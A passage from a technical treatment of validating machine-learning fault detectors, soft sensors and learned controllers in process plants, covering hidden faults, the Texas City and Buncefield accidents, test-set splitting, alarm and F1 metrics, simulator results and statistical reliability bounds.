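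Islam and Carden did not test the product-specific detectors on a physical plant. The detectors also need the correct product label. On the example reactor, taking the label from the open feed valves would be safer than taking it from the production schedule, which can be out of date.

### Faults that the control loop hides

A control loop keeps its measurement steady, so it also hides the effects of many faults on that measurement. As the reactor's jacket fouls, the PID controller opens the coolant valve further to hold the temperature. If the valve starts at 60% open and needs another five percentage points each month, it is fully open after eight months, and the temperature reading stays at 110 °C throughout. In the ninth month the valve can't open any further, so the temperature starts to rise.

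A fault detector that receives only temperatures would have no evidence of the fault for eight months. The valve position changes as the jacket fouls, so the detector needs the controller's output as an input. It also needs the feed rate, to distinguish a fouled jacket from a reactor that is generating more heat because its feed rate has risen. Replacing the PID loop with a learned controller doesn't remove the problem, since a good learned controller would also hold the temperature steady as the jacket fouled.

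The same feedback can corrupt training data. In the historian's records, the reactor tends to be hot when the valve is wide open, because the PID loop opened the valve in response to the heat. A model fitted to these records could associate more cooling with a higher temperature. A learned controller based on that model might then close the valve to cool the reactor. Engineers can avoid this by making small, deliberate changes to the valve position that do not depend on the temperature, and recording what happens.

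Sticking valves add another error. Friction can hold a valve still until the signal has changed by, say, 3%, after which the valve jumps. If the controller raises its signal from 60% to 62%, the valve stays at 60%. Many data historians would record the signal rather than the valve's position, so the data shows more cooling than the reactor received. The controller keeps raising its signal until the valve jumps too far, then lowers it until the valve jumps too far the other way, and the temperature swings up and down. A model trained on months of such swings may treat them as normal. A position sensor on the valve, or a flow meter on the coolant line, would show whether the valve had moved.

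### Delays and the point of no return

Some plants pass the point of no return before any reading looks wrong. Take the stalled reaction again, with the reactor at 90 °C and feed still entering. The thermometer shows a steady and rather low temperature. If all the unreacted material then reacted at once, it would raise the temperature by about

ΔT = x·ΔH / c

Here x is the unreacted share of the contents by mass, ΔH is the heat each kilogram of unreacted material releases, and c is the heat capacity of the contents. With ΔH = 1,000 kJ/kg and c = 2 kJ/kg per °C, each 1% of unreacted material adds 5 °C when it reacts. If the share grows by one percentage point every ten minutes, then after 80 minutes a sudden restart could take the reactor from 90 °C to the trip's limit of 130 °C, even if the operators stopped the feed at that moment. After two hours it could reach 150 °C. These figures ignore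 cooling, which would help only if it could keep up with the reaction.

A model that predicts the reactor's temperature could be accurate to a tenth of a degree throughout the two hours and still give no warning. Engineers will also train a fault detector to treat the build-up as normal operation if they label data as faulty only once the temperature leaves its normal range. They should label the fault from when it began, even though nobody could have noticed it at the time.

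### One failure that affects many inputs

A model with many inputs can often tolerate one bad sensor, because its reading conflicts with the others. The model loses this protection when one failure affects many inputs at once. Eight of the reactor's thermometers might share an input card. If the card freezes, all eight keep their last values, which remain consistent with one another. A lost network connection can freeze all 50 sensors, and a clock error can combine this minute's flows with temperatures from ten minutes ago.

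Fault tree analysis can find such failures. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* uses it alongside HAZOP. Engineers start from an unwanted event, such as the controller receiving a temperature that is too low, and work down through AND and OR gates to the component faults that could cause it. If the same input card appears under several branches, they should test the model with all of the card's readings frozen together. Tests that corrupt one input at a time would miss this case. An intruder can also falsify several readings at once so that they agree, which makes the list of shared equipment useful for security too.

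### Texas City: the level reading fell as the tower filled

Misleading level readings led to two accidents in 2005. Neither plant used a machine-learning component, but investigators reconstructed both accidents in enough detail for us to examine what such a component could have inferred from the same readings.

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a distillation tower after a month of maintenance. The tower was 170 feet tall, but its level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. Feed flowed in for about three hours while the outlet valve was shut. The level reading fell from 97% to 78% of the transmitter's span, indicating 7.9 feet of liquid, while the real level rose to 158 feet. The CSB traced the false reading to a transmitter calibrated for the wrong liquid density. The reading fell because the liquid became less dense as it warmed.

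A separate high-level switch failed to sound the alarm, and the tower's sight glass was too dirty to read. Liquid overflowed from the top of the tower, passed through the relief valves to a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded and killed people in and around nearby trailers.

The operator at the control board expected the level to fall as the tower heated up, so the false reading looked right. A fault detector that received only the level reading would probably have raised no alarm either, because the reading stayed within the instrument's range and fell gradually. Training on earlier start-ups could have made the detector worse, because liquid had risen above the transmitter's range in 15 of the previous 19, and the detector would have learned that overfilling was normal.

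The flow readings were more useful, although one of them was also wrong. At 10:10 a.m. the control system showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving, when there was probably no outflow. Even with the false figure, the tower was gaining 15,900 barrels a day, which for its volume is about 30 feet an hour, ignoring any vapour that left at the top. At that rate, the level should have crossed the transmitter's whole span in ten minutes.

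A learned component that received both flows might have detected this contradiction if its training had covered similar conditions, but a simple mass balance, which subtracts outflow from inflow, would have detected it without training. The operators' displays did not include this calculation and showed the two flows on different screens.

The response also came too late. Liquid began to leave the tower at 12:59 p.m., and by 1:02 the outflow matched the inflow. The level kept rising because the liquid was still expanding as it warmed, and it overflowed at 1:14. The hot liquid leaving the tower also heated the incoming feed, which warmed the tower faster. Opening the outlet valve would have been the right action at 10 a.m., but by 1 p.m. it contributed to the overflow. A learned controller trained to open that valve at high levels could have done the same thing, which is why analysts using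 STPA examine the context of an action.

HAZOP teams had studied the unit in 1993, 1998 and 2003, and none identified that overfilling could send liquid through the relief valves. In a separate review of the relief system, overfilling was judged not credible, partly because the tower had a level transmitter and an alarm. A team studying a learned component should therefore apply the guide words to its inputs as well as its output. Applying "too low" to the level reading would have led the HAZOP teams directly to the failure that occurred.

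### Buncefield: the level reading stopped moving

At the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, Tank 912 was filling with petrol on the night of 10 December 2005. Its gauge stuck at 3:05 the next morning and stopped registering the rising level, according to *Buncefield*, an account of the causes by the British regulators, the COMAH Competent Authority. Three alarms depended on that gauge, so none could sound. An independent switch should have shut off the pipeline, but it was inoperable because a padlock was missing from its test lever. The tank overflowed at 5:37, and the vapour exploded shortly after six.

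A flat reading could mean a stuck gauge, but it could also mean that the delivery had paused or that the tank was supplying road tankers as fast as it filled. The supervisors could not easily tell which, because they had no flow readings for the pipeline. Shortly before the explosion, its flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge.

The same readings would have been just as ambiguous to a learned component. It might have flagged that the level had been flat for unusually long, but the gauge had already stuck 14 times since the end of August, and staff had logged only some of those faults. A detector trained on data from those months as examples of normal operation could have learned to classify a stuck gauge as normal.

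Flow readings would have made the check easy. At 550 cubic metres an hour, a tank gains about nine cubic metres a minute, so if the level reading stayed flat for ten minutes, more than 90 cubic metres would be unaccounted for. The COMAH Competent Authority notes that later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed. The EU's Joint Research Centre reports that the installed system could already compare a tank's actual movement with the movement an operator had entered, but that it was apparently not set up correctly for Tank 912. Neither check needed machine learning, although the two accounts seem to differ on what the installed version could do.

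## Building the test set and reading the scores

A hazard review lists the ways a learned component could fail, and the tests should show how the component behaves in each case. Rows picked at random from the plant's data historian won't show this, so it is better to decide which conditions to test before looking at what data is available.

### The operating envelope as a table

The operating envelope is the stated range of conditions in which the plant may use the component. Engineers can write it as a table, with a row for each operating mode and a column for each disturbance from the hazard review, and then count how often each combination occurs in the records. For the example reactor, ten years of records might give these counts:

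| Mode | Occasions | Stuck sensor | Fouled jacket | Stalled reaction | Loss of cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making product A | 60 runs | 14 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Making product B | 60 runs | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Start-up | 20 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Change of product | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shutdown | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table counts each event once, however many rows it fills. A loss of cooling fills 20 rows and a thermometer that sticks for four days fills 5,760, but a detector that flags every row of either event has passed only one test.

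Half of the 20 disturbance cells are empty. The worst gap is loss of cooling while the reactor makes product B, which releases more heat than product A. Engineers could fill it with a simulation or a staged test, or they could remove the condition from the envelope, so that operators switch the component off whenever the reactor makes B. Reporting the gap without filling it is acceptable only if no safety claim depends on the component.

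A cell can contain many runs and still cover only a narrow range of operating conditions. If the plant has made product B only in winter, all 60 runs had cold cooling water, and the first summer run will have warmer water than any of them.

### Splitting the data by time

Machine-learning practitioners often assign rows to the training and test sets at random. On plant data this makes the test far too easy, because one minute's readings are almost the same as the next minute's. If 70% of the rows go into training, a test row has a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²) of having at least one immediate neighbour there. A model can then score well by matching test rows to near-copies in the training set.

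A split by time avoids most of this. For the reactor, engineers could train on the first seven years, set the alarm threshold on the eighth and test on the last two. This also tests whether the model still works after the jacket and catalyst have aged. If they split by production run instead, they have to keep each run and each fault entirely on one side of the split. The plant's only loss of cooling should go into the test set, assuming the detector can learn from normal data alone.

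Splitting the data by time does not prevent all leaks. If a model reads windows of, say, 30 consecutive readings, a window can straddle the boundary between periods, so engineers should build the windows separately on each side. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) also discarded a few windows between neighbouring periods. Any parameters used to scale the data should be calculated from the training period only.

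### Unrecorded faults in the training data

Most fault detectors learn from data that engineers believe to be normal. If that data includes faults that nobody recorded, like some of the gauge failures at Buncefield, the detector learns to treat them as normal.

In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage such contamination does. They used data from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed on which researchers stage attacks, and trained 11 detectors on normal records. They then mixed in attack records labelled as normal, in amounts equal to 1% to 10% of the training data, and tested each detector on clean data.

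With 1% contamination of the training data, some of the best detectors became much less accurate. The F1 score of a nearest-neighbour detector fell from 0.85 to 0.34, and that of an LSTM autoencoder, a neural network that reads sequences, fell from 0.88 to 0.44. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older statistical method, started lower at 0.81 but never lost more than 0.045, even at 10% contamination. The nearest-neighbour detector scores a reading by its distance to the fifth-closest training record, so a few similar attack records are enough to make a later attack look normal. PCA summarises the whole training set, and a few bad records barely change the summary. Stability alone isn't enough, however. The isolation forest, another older method, lost nothing to contamination, but it missed 42% of attack readings even after clean training.

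For the reactor, 1% of a year's data is 5,256 rows, or less than four days. A thermometer that stuck unnoticed over a long weekend would affect nearly that many rows. However, the experiment used attacks on a single testbed, and ordinary faults might do more or less harm. When Ozbek and colleagues chose records that resembled normal operation, those records were often less damaging at low levels. They also split the data randomly for their simpler detectors, which they acknowledge can separate adjacent readings.

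They kept the test data clean, but a plant can't assume its own data is clean. If the reactor's test set contains an unrecorded fault, a detector that correctly flags it is counted as raising a false alarm, and a worse detector that misses it scores higher. Engineers should therefore check all the data. They can search for flat readings, compare the heat released with the heat removed, and match the dates against maintenance orders and alarm logs. It also helps to train a simple detector and inspect by hand the few hundred "normal" rows that it ranks as most unusual.

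### Why nearly every alarm is false

Suppose the reactor's fault detector has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it flags one normal reading in 1,000, and that it catches 99% of cooling losses. Both figures sound good. With one loss of cooling every ten years, the expected alarms are

false alarms: 525,600 × 0.001 ≈ 526 a year

true alarms: 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 a year

About one alarm in 5,300 is a real loss of cooling. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only one false alarm in ten years, a false-positive rate of about one in five million. If the detector caught all 38 faults in the coverage table, about one alarm in 140 would be real.

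Accuracy, the share of readings that a detector classifies correctly, gives the wrong ranking here. This detector is about 99.9% accurate, but one that never fires is 99.9996% accurate.

False alarms tend to cluster, because their causes, such as a noisy sensor, a fresh catalyst or a start-up, last for a while. Spread evenly over a year, 526 false alarms would come about 17 hours apart. But suppose 300 of them fall in the year's two start-ups. Operators then get one about every five minutes during each 12-hour start-up, when they are busiest and accidents are most likely, and about 0.6 a day for the rest of the year.

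Clustering also weakens the common remedy of waiting for three flagged readings in a row before raising the alarm. If false positives were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 1,900 years. Such runs are common within a cluster, so the remedy removes far fewer false alarms than that figure suggests. It also delays every true alarm by two minutes.

### Precision, recall and detection delay

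Precision is the share of flagged readings that are really faulty, and recall is the share of faulty readings that the detector flags. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector that never fires has a recall of zero, so it can't win on F1 as it does on accuracy. But precision, and therefore F1, depends heavily on how common faults are in the test data. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) gives a formula that amounts to

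precision = R·π / (R·π + F·(1 − π))

where R is recall, F is the false-positive rate and π is the share of readings that are faulty. In the SWaT data, 12% of readings come from attacks. A detector with a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have a precision of 99.3% there and an F1 of 0.99. On the reactor, where cooling losses account for 20 readings in more than five million, the same two rates give a precision of 0.4% and an F1 of less than 0.01. (Precision is higher than one in 5,300 because it counts each of the 20 readings, not each loss of cooling.) An F1 score from a benchmark therefore says very little about a plant where faults are rarer.

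None of these measures includes the detection delay, the time from the start of a fault to the first alarm. The reactor reaches its trip point 12 minutes after losing cooling. If a detector flags every reading from the tenth minute onwards, its recall is about 55%, but operators get only two minutes to act. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a survey of such measures, describes a stricter rule that counts a fault as detected only if the alarm comes within the fault's first k readings. With k = 5, any detection that counts would give operators at least seven minutes before the trip, and this detector would score zero.

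### How point adjustment inflates scores

Many published scores depend on a procedure called point adjustment. If the detector flags any reading within a fault, the procedure counts every reading in that fault as detected and then calculates precision, recall and F1. This makes some sense, because a single alarm may be enough for an operator to look at the trend and find the whole problem.

Point adjustment greatly inflates scores when faults are long. A detector that flags 10% of readings at random has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of missing every reading in a 20-reading fault, so it "detects" 88% of such faults without using any information about the plant. If 12% of the readings are faulty, as in SWaT, point adjustment raises its F1 from 0.11 to 0.68. On the reactor, the same detector would raise 144 false alarms a day. Requiring an alarm within the first five readings of a fault cuts its detection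 rate from 88% to 41%.

The effect on real detectors can be just as large. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), point adjustment raises a detector's recall from 0.20 to 0.79 and its F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

Researchers have since proposed replacements. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested them by scoring random detectors on 250 data series. A random detector passed if it reached 90% of the best score among six real ones. In a single run, it passed on at most 11% of the series under any of the new measures, which makes them a clear improvement. But when Lyu ran random detectors repeatedly and kept the best score, they passed much more often under a lenient measure called affiliation-F1, on a quarter of the series with three attempts and on 98% with 41. Under measures based on precision and recall, they passed on only 6% to 14% even with 41 attempts,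 because random alarms can't have a precision much above the share of readings that are faulty.

Developers normally train a network more than once, because different random starting points give different results. A plant comparing suppliers should ask each one how many versions it trained and what every version scored. It should also refuse point-adjusted scores unless the supplier gives the unadjusted ones too.

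### Small average errors in soft sensors

Averages cause a similar problem for soft sensors. Suppose the reactor's soft sensor estimates the share of unreacted material to within 0.1 percentage points in ordinary operation. Once in the year the reaction stalls for two hours, and the true share rises by 12 points while the estimate stays where it was. The error averages six points over those 120 readings. Over the whole year, the average error is

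(525,480 × 0.1 + 120 × 6) / 525,600 = 0.101 points

The stall raised the average error by only about 1%, from 0.100 to 0.101. Yet by the end of the stall, the estimate is wrong by 12 points, enough material to heat the reactor by 60 °C if it all reacts at once. Squaring the errors before averaging gives large ones more weight, but the result would still be well under one point.

Engineers should report the size and direction of the soft sensor's largest error in each condition. An overestimate of unreacted material reduces production somewhat, but an underestimate can lead operators to keep feeding a stalled reactor.

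The test data may not contain the error. Engineers usually train soft sensors on laboratory samples, and if the plant takes one every eight hours, a two-hour stall has a one in four chance of being sampled. They can take extra samples during upsets, or use the heat balance afterwards to estimate how much material had built up.

### From a simulator to a real plant

Much of the published evidence for fault detectors comes from the Tennessee Eastman simulator. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) describes the simulator's data as much better behaved than real process data, because it comes from a physical model with some noise added. In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) ran 30 detection methods on data from two pilot distillation plants. The average scores were far below those usual for the simulator,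 and no method was consistently best. Better data is starting to appear. The *NoBOOM* collection, for example, includes labelled records from a running process at the chemical company BASF.

In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) compared the simulator with a real plant at a fixed false-alarm rate. The plant was a liquid-sodium test loop with 143 measured channels, compared with 53 in the simulator. Blakely trained 11 detectors separately on normal data from each process, then tested them on artificial disturbances meant to represent cyberattacks. Seven of these disturbances were possible on both processes.

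An alarm budget is the number of false alarms per day or week that operators agree to accept. With a reading every 30 seconds, a detector makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows about three false alarms a day. Blakely chose this rate before seeing any results and measured what share of the disturbed readings each detector flagged without exceeding it. The table gives the best result from the four classical detectors, such as PCA, and the best from the two neural networks.

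| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Small set-point changes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Related readings shifted together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Noisy, imprecise sensors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
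| Replayed earlier readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A detector's firing rate on the simulator was a poor guide to its rate on the plant. The neural networks flagged every reading with sensor drift on the simulator but only 10% of such readings on the plant. The classical detectors did much better, but the share of oscillating-flow readings they flagged fell from 100% to 6%. These are shares of readings, so a detector that flagged only 10% of them could still alert operators at some point during the disturbance.

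The ranking of the detectors carried over better. At the 0.1% budget, about 22% of detector pairs were in the opposite order on the two processes. The rank correlation was positive at every budget Blakely tried, but its statistical significance depended on how he combined the results. He claims only a positive association. Rankings differed more between disturbances on one process than between the two processes. That suggests a simulator can help a plant shortlist detectors, provided the trial includes many kinds of fault, but the detection rate has to come from the plant's own data.

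The comparison can't show that simulation itself caused the difference, because a sodium loop and a chemical plant differ in many other ways. The plant also ran almost entirely at steady state, with no start-ups or shutdowns in its labelled records. Blakely expects neural networks to do relatively better in a plant that often changes state, but nobody has tested this in the same way. He set the alarm thresholds on the detectors' training data, so false alarms on new data could exceed the budget.

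### Which part of a detector fails

Thresholds can miss their intended false-alarm rate by a wide margin. When Shi and colleagues tested five detectors on the SWaT data, a threshold that should have flagged 1% of normal readings flagged about 80% of them for four of the detectors. On the reactor, that rate would produce more than 1,100 false alarms a day.

A poor score doesn't reveal whether the threshold or something else is at fault. Many detectors predict what each reading should be, subtract the prediction from the actual reading to get a residual, and turn the residuals into a score and then an alarm. Shi and colleagues propose a workflow for checking these parts in order. It measures how unusual the residuals are at each moment by

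e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

where r is the list of residuals, and μ and Σ are their mean and covariance in normal training data. A residual that hardly varies in normal operation counts for more than one that often does.

1. Check whether μ and Σ still describe normal operation. Take the median of e for each hour and then the median of those values, and divide by half the number of residuals, which is roughly what e should average if nothing has changed. If the result is below 3, keep the old values. If it is above 10, try refitting them on recent data.
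2. Check whether faulty readings have a higher e than normal ones. The measure is AUC, the probability that a random faulty reading scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. If AUC stays low, try another scoring rule or a different model.
3. Keep the residuals fixed and try other scoring rules and thresholds.

The workflow worked fairly well on 15 combinations of five detectors and three testbeds. Average AUC was 0.751 without refitting, 0.759 with refitting everywhere, and 0.809 with refitting only where the first check recommended it. All eight combinations that passed the check got worse after refitting. However, refitting can make a detector treat a long fault as normal. The cut-offs of 3 and 10 also worked badly on short batch processes, where only five of 17 flagged recordings improved.

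One of the SWaT detectors shows why the separate checks are useful. Its AUC was 0.84, so it separated attacks from normal operation quite well, and its 80% false-positive rate came mostly from an outdated threshold, which could be fixed without replacing the model. When Shi and colleagues continually recalculated the threshold from recent readings, the rate fell to 3.3%, and the detector still flagged 71% of attack readings.

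A model that predicts normal data more accurately can make detection worse. Shi and colleagues reduced another detector's prediction error on normal data by 27%. After they refitted μ and Σ to the new residuals, the detector caught 50% of attack readings at a 1% false-positive rate, down from 67%.

### A scorecard by condition

The results should go back into the table of conditions. For the reactor's fault detector and soft sensor, the last two years of data might give this scorecard:

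| Condition | Data | Faults caught within five minutes | False alarms | Largest soft-sensor underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making product A | 480 days | 3 of 3 stuck sensors, 1 of 1 fouled jackets, 1 of 1 losses of cooling | 0.2 a day | 0.4 points |
| Making product A, reaction stalled | 1 event | 0 of 1 | None | 12 points |
| Making product B | 240 days | 1 of 2 stuck sensors; no loss of cooling in the data | 0.5 a day | 0.9 points |
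| Start-up | 4 | 0 of 1 stuck sensors | 150 per start-up | 3 points |
| Change of product | 24 | No faults in the data | 10 per change | 2 points |
| Shutdown | 4 | No faults in the data | None | 1 point |

(For a fouled jacket, which develops over months, the five minutes would run from an agreed level of fouling.)

Pooling these results gives a false-positive rate of 0.1%, six of nine faults caught and an average soft-sensor error of about 0.1 points. Readers could not tell from these figures that the detector is nearly useless during start-up, or that the soft sensor fails in the one condition where operators most need it. The multi-product experiment by Islam and Carden had the same problem, because readers could not tell from the pooled detector's AUC of 0.68, against 0.72 for the product-specific detectors, that it had missed changeovers.

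It also matters to report each type of fault in a separate row. One of Blakely's detectors measured only how fast readings were changing. It caught four kinds of disturbance on the plant almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance when readings shifted by a constant amount, and it scored frozen sensors as less anomalous than healthy ones. An average over all the disturbances would have hidden these differences and made the detector look mediocre.

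Small cells give noisy figures. If the component detects one of two stuck sensors, its detection rate is 50%, and a single further event would change that to 33% or 67%. Confidence bounds can show how uncertain such a rate is. Pooling a small cell with others doesn't tell us more about it, because a million readings from steady production contain almost no information about start-ups. Giving counts instead of percentages at least lets the reader see how little evidence there is.

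Engineers can sometimes merge cells if they have a physical reason and decide before seeing the results. A stuck thermometer probably looks much the same whichever product the reactor is making, so engineers could count the five stuck sensors in the two production rows together. Losses of cooling should stay separate, because the reactor heats up faster with product B.

Some cells will also look bad by chance. If each of 20 cells has a 5% chance of an unlucky result, the chance of at least one unlucky result is 64%. A bad cell is therefore a reason to collect or stage more events of that kind before drawing a conclusion. If engineers instead adjust the detector until it catches the stuck sensor it missed at start-up, that event has become training data, and they need another such event to test the new version.

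## Estimating how often the component fails in rare conditions

The example reactor's fault detector caught the only loss of cooling in its test data. A detector that missed 95% of cooling losses would still have had a 5% chance of catching it, so one success rules out only extremely high miss rates. To claim a low failure rate, engineers need either a lot of failure-free operation or some other reason to trust the component.

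### The bound from failure-free operation

Suppose a component fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. Its chance of running for n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If the failure rate were higher than this bound, the component would very probably have failed already. The table applies the bound to a learned controller on the coolant valve, assuming that each failure puts one demand on the trip.

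| Operation without a failure | 95% upper bound per hour | Added demands on the trip, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 840 hours | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 31 a year |
| 1 year | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 a year |
| 4 years (about 35,000 hours) | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.75 a year |
| 30 years | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 a year |
| 342 years | 10⁻⁶ | 0.009 a year |

The first row uses the length of the initial trial on ENEOS Materials' distillation column. Four years without a failure is still compatible with 0.75 extra demands a year. That would raise the example reactor's expected rate of runaways to (0.1 + 0.75) × 0.005 = 0.00425 a year, or one every 235 years, compared with one every 2,000 years without the controller. The true rate may be far lower, but four years of records are too few to establish that. If the controller fails once in the period, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

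For a function that acts on demand, the calculation uses the number of demands instead of hours. If the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives 299 demands without a failure to show a PFD below 0.01, and 598 to match the reactor's existing trip, which has a PFD of 0.005. If the reactor loses cooling once every ten years, 299 demands would take about 3,000 years.

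### What the bound assumes

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but a learned component is likely to fail more often in unfamiliar conditions. Four years of operation on the reactor include only eight start-ups. If the controller handled all eight without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability per start-up is 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or 31%.

The plant and the model must also stay the same. If engineers retrain the controller every month, each new version starts with no operating record, and a month without failure can bound its failure rate no lower than 36 a year. Changing the catalyst or cleaning the jacket also makes it uncertain whether the earlier record applies, although engineers may have physical reasons to carry over some of it.

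The bound also assumes that someone notices every failure. If an operator sees the temperature rising and switches to manual control, the trip never acts and the historian may record nothing unusual. If the staff notice only half the failures, the true bound is twice as high.

For demands, the formula is valid only if the tests are independent and typical of real events. Replaying the reactor's one recorded loss of cooling 299 times with a little noise added is closer to running one test than 299 independent ones.

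### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) applies these formulas to software whose probability of failure must not exceed 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, a typical aviation target. Software that just meets this target has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. On average, the first failure would take over a million years to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

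Developers can instead test the software, repair each bug and extrapolate the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

Successive repairs also bring less and less improvement. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports data from a command and control system in which the total testing time was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. Faults that often cause failures show up early, so the remaining faults take longer to find and each contributes less to the failure rate. A bad repair can make the software worse by an unknown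 amount. The same caution applies to retraining a model after each failure.

Redundancy does not avoid the problem either. If three programs each fail once in a million runs and vote on the answer, at least two should fail together about three times in 10¹² runs, provided their errors are independent. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and their failures coincided far more often than independence would predict. Proving independence takes as much testing as proving the reliability of the whole system, because engineers have to observe the joint failures directly. Learned components probably have the same weakness. If two neural networks were trained on data from the reactor's historian, the training data for both would contain no example of a cooling loss with product B.

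Littlewood and Strigini start from a different question: how long is the software likely to keep working? If an observer has no prior opinion and sees no failures in a time t₀, the chance of a further time t without failure is

R = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 840 hours without a failure, the chance of running another 840 hours without one is one half, and the chance of running another four years is about 2%. Prior belief can raise these figures, but it has to be strong. In one example, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must already believe in the million-hour figure before testing begins.

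These arguments concern very low failure rates, and many process plants can tolerate much higher ones. Butler and Finelli reserve "ultrareliability" for rates below 10⁻⁷ an hour. To add no more than 0.1 demands a year on the reactor's trip, a controller needs a failure rate of about 10⁻⁵ an hour. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say the limit on what can be validated depends on the system and on how much evidence its owners can feasibly collect. They deny having set a fixed limit, such as a PFD of 10⁻⁴, although other writers have credited them with one.

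Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. He adds that developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, but another part acknowledges that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

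### Adding evidence from before the tests

Engineers usually know something about a component before they test it. In a Bayesian calculation, they express this knowledge as a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible PFD, and update it with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete distribution. An engineer might defend the statement "I am 90% confident that the PFD is below 0.01" but have no basis for saying how the 90% is spread between 0 and 0.01.

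Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the statements that the engineer can defend. It considers every prior that fits them and reports the worst result. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution. Divide the possible PFDs into intervals, and let pᵢ be the engineer's probability for interval i. After k demands without a failure, the lowest possible probability of handling the next m demands is

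φ = min [ Σ pᵢ(1 − xᵢ)^(k+m) / Σ pᵢ(1 − xᵢ)^k ]

where each xᵢ can be any value in its interval. The worst prior puts all of an interval's probability on a single value. It isn't what the engineer believes, only the least favourable belief that fits the stated evidence.

The table below uses this formula with m = 1, so 1 − φ is the worst-case probability that the component fails on the next demand.

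| Belief before testing | No tests | 50 successes | 299 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% confident that the PFD is at most 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.0108 | 0.0101 |
| The same, and 50% confident that it is at most 0.001 | 0.105 | 0.0048 | 0.0019 |

In the upper row, the first 50 tests produce nearly all of the reduction in the result. Before testing, the remaining 10% of doubt allows for a component that always fails, and even a few successes rule that out. Further tests reduce the result only slightly and can never bring it below 0.01, because a PFD of exactly 0.01 fits everything the engineer has said. In the lower row, the extra belief reduces the result after 299 tests by a factor of five.

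So the result depends heavily on a number that did not come from the tests. The engineer might base that number on the same model's record at similar reactors, or on a physical argument that limits the model's errors. A good development process is weaker evidence than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded all n times it was used, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a supplier's last nine models all met their targets, the next model still has a one in eleven chance of missing its target.

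Another weakness is the assumption that tests are independent. Salako and Muhammad report earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly affected the conservative results. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may not be independent. This matters for plants, where many of the tests may share one simulator or one set of historical records.

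### Needing less from the component

A plant can also choose a design that relies less on the learned component. If the reactor's owners can accept 0.4 added demands a year, because the separate trip stops all but one in 200, the controller needs 3/0.4 = 7.5 years of failure-free operation. If the controller had to keep runaways to one in 2,000 years without the trip, it would need 6,000 years.

Pairing a complicated protective channel with a very simple one can help too, if engineers can argue that the simple one might contain no design errors at all. Littlewood and Strigini mention such designs in their 2011 article. For design errors, the calculation is

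P(both fail) ≤ PFD of the complicated channel × P(the simple channel is imperfect)

If a learned detector misses one cooling loss in ten, and there is a 1% chance that a fixed low-flow rule contains an error, the probability that both miss a given cooling loss is at most 0.001. Multiplying the two numbers is easier to justify here than multiplying the failure rates of two fallible programs, because whether the rule contains an error does not depend on which cooling loss occurs next. The engineers' estimates of the two numbers can still be wrong for the same reason, and hardware failures need a separate calculation.

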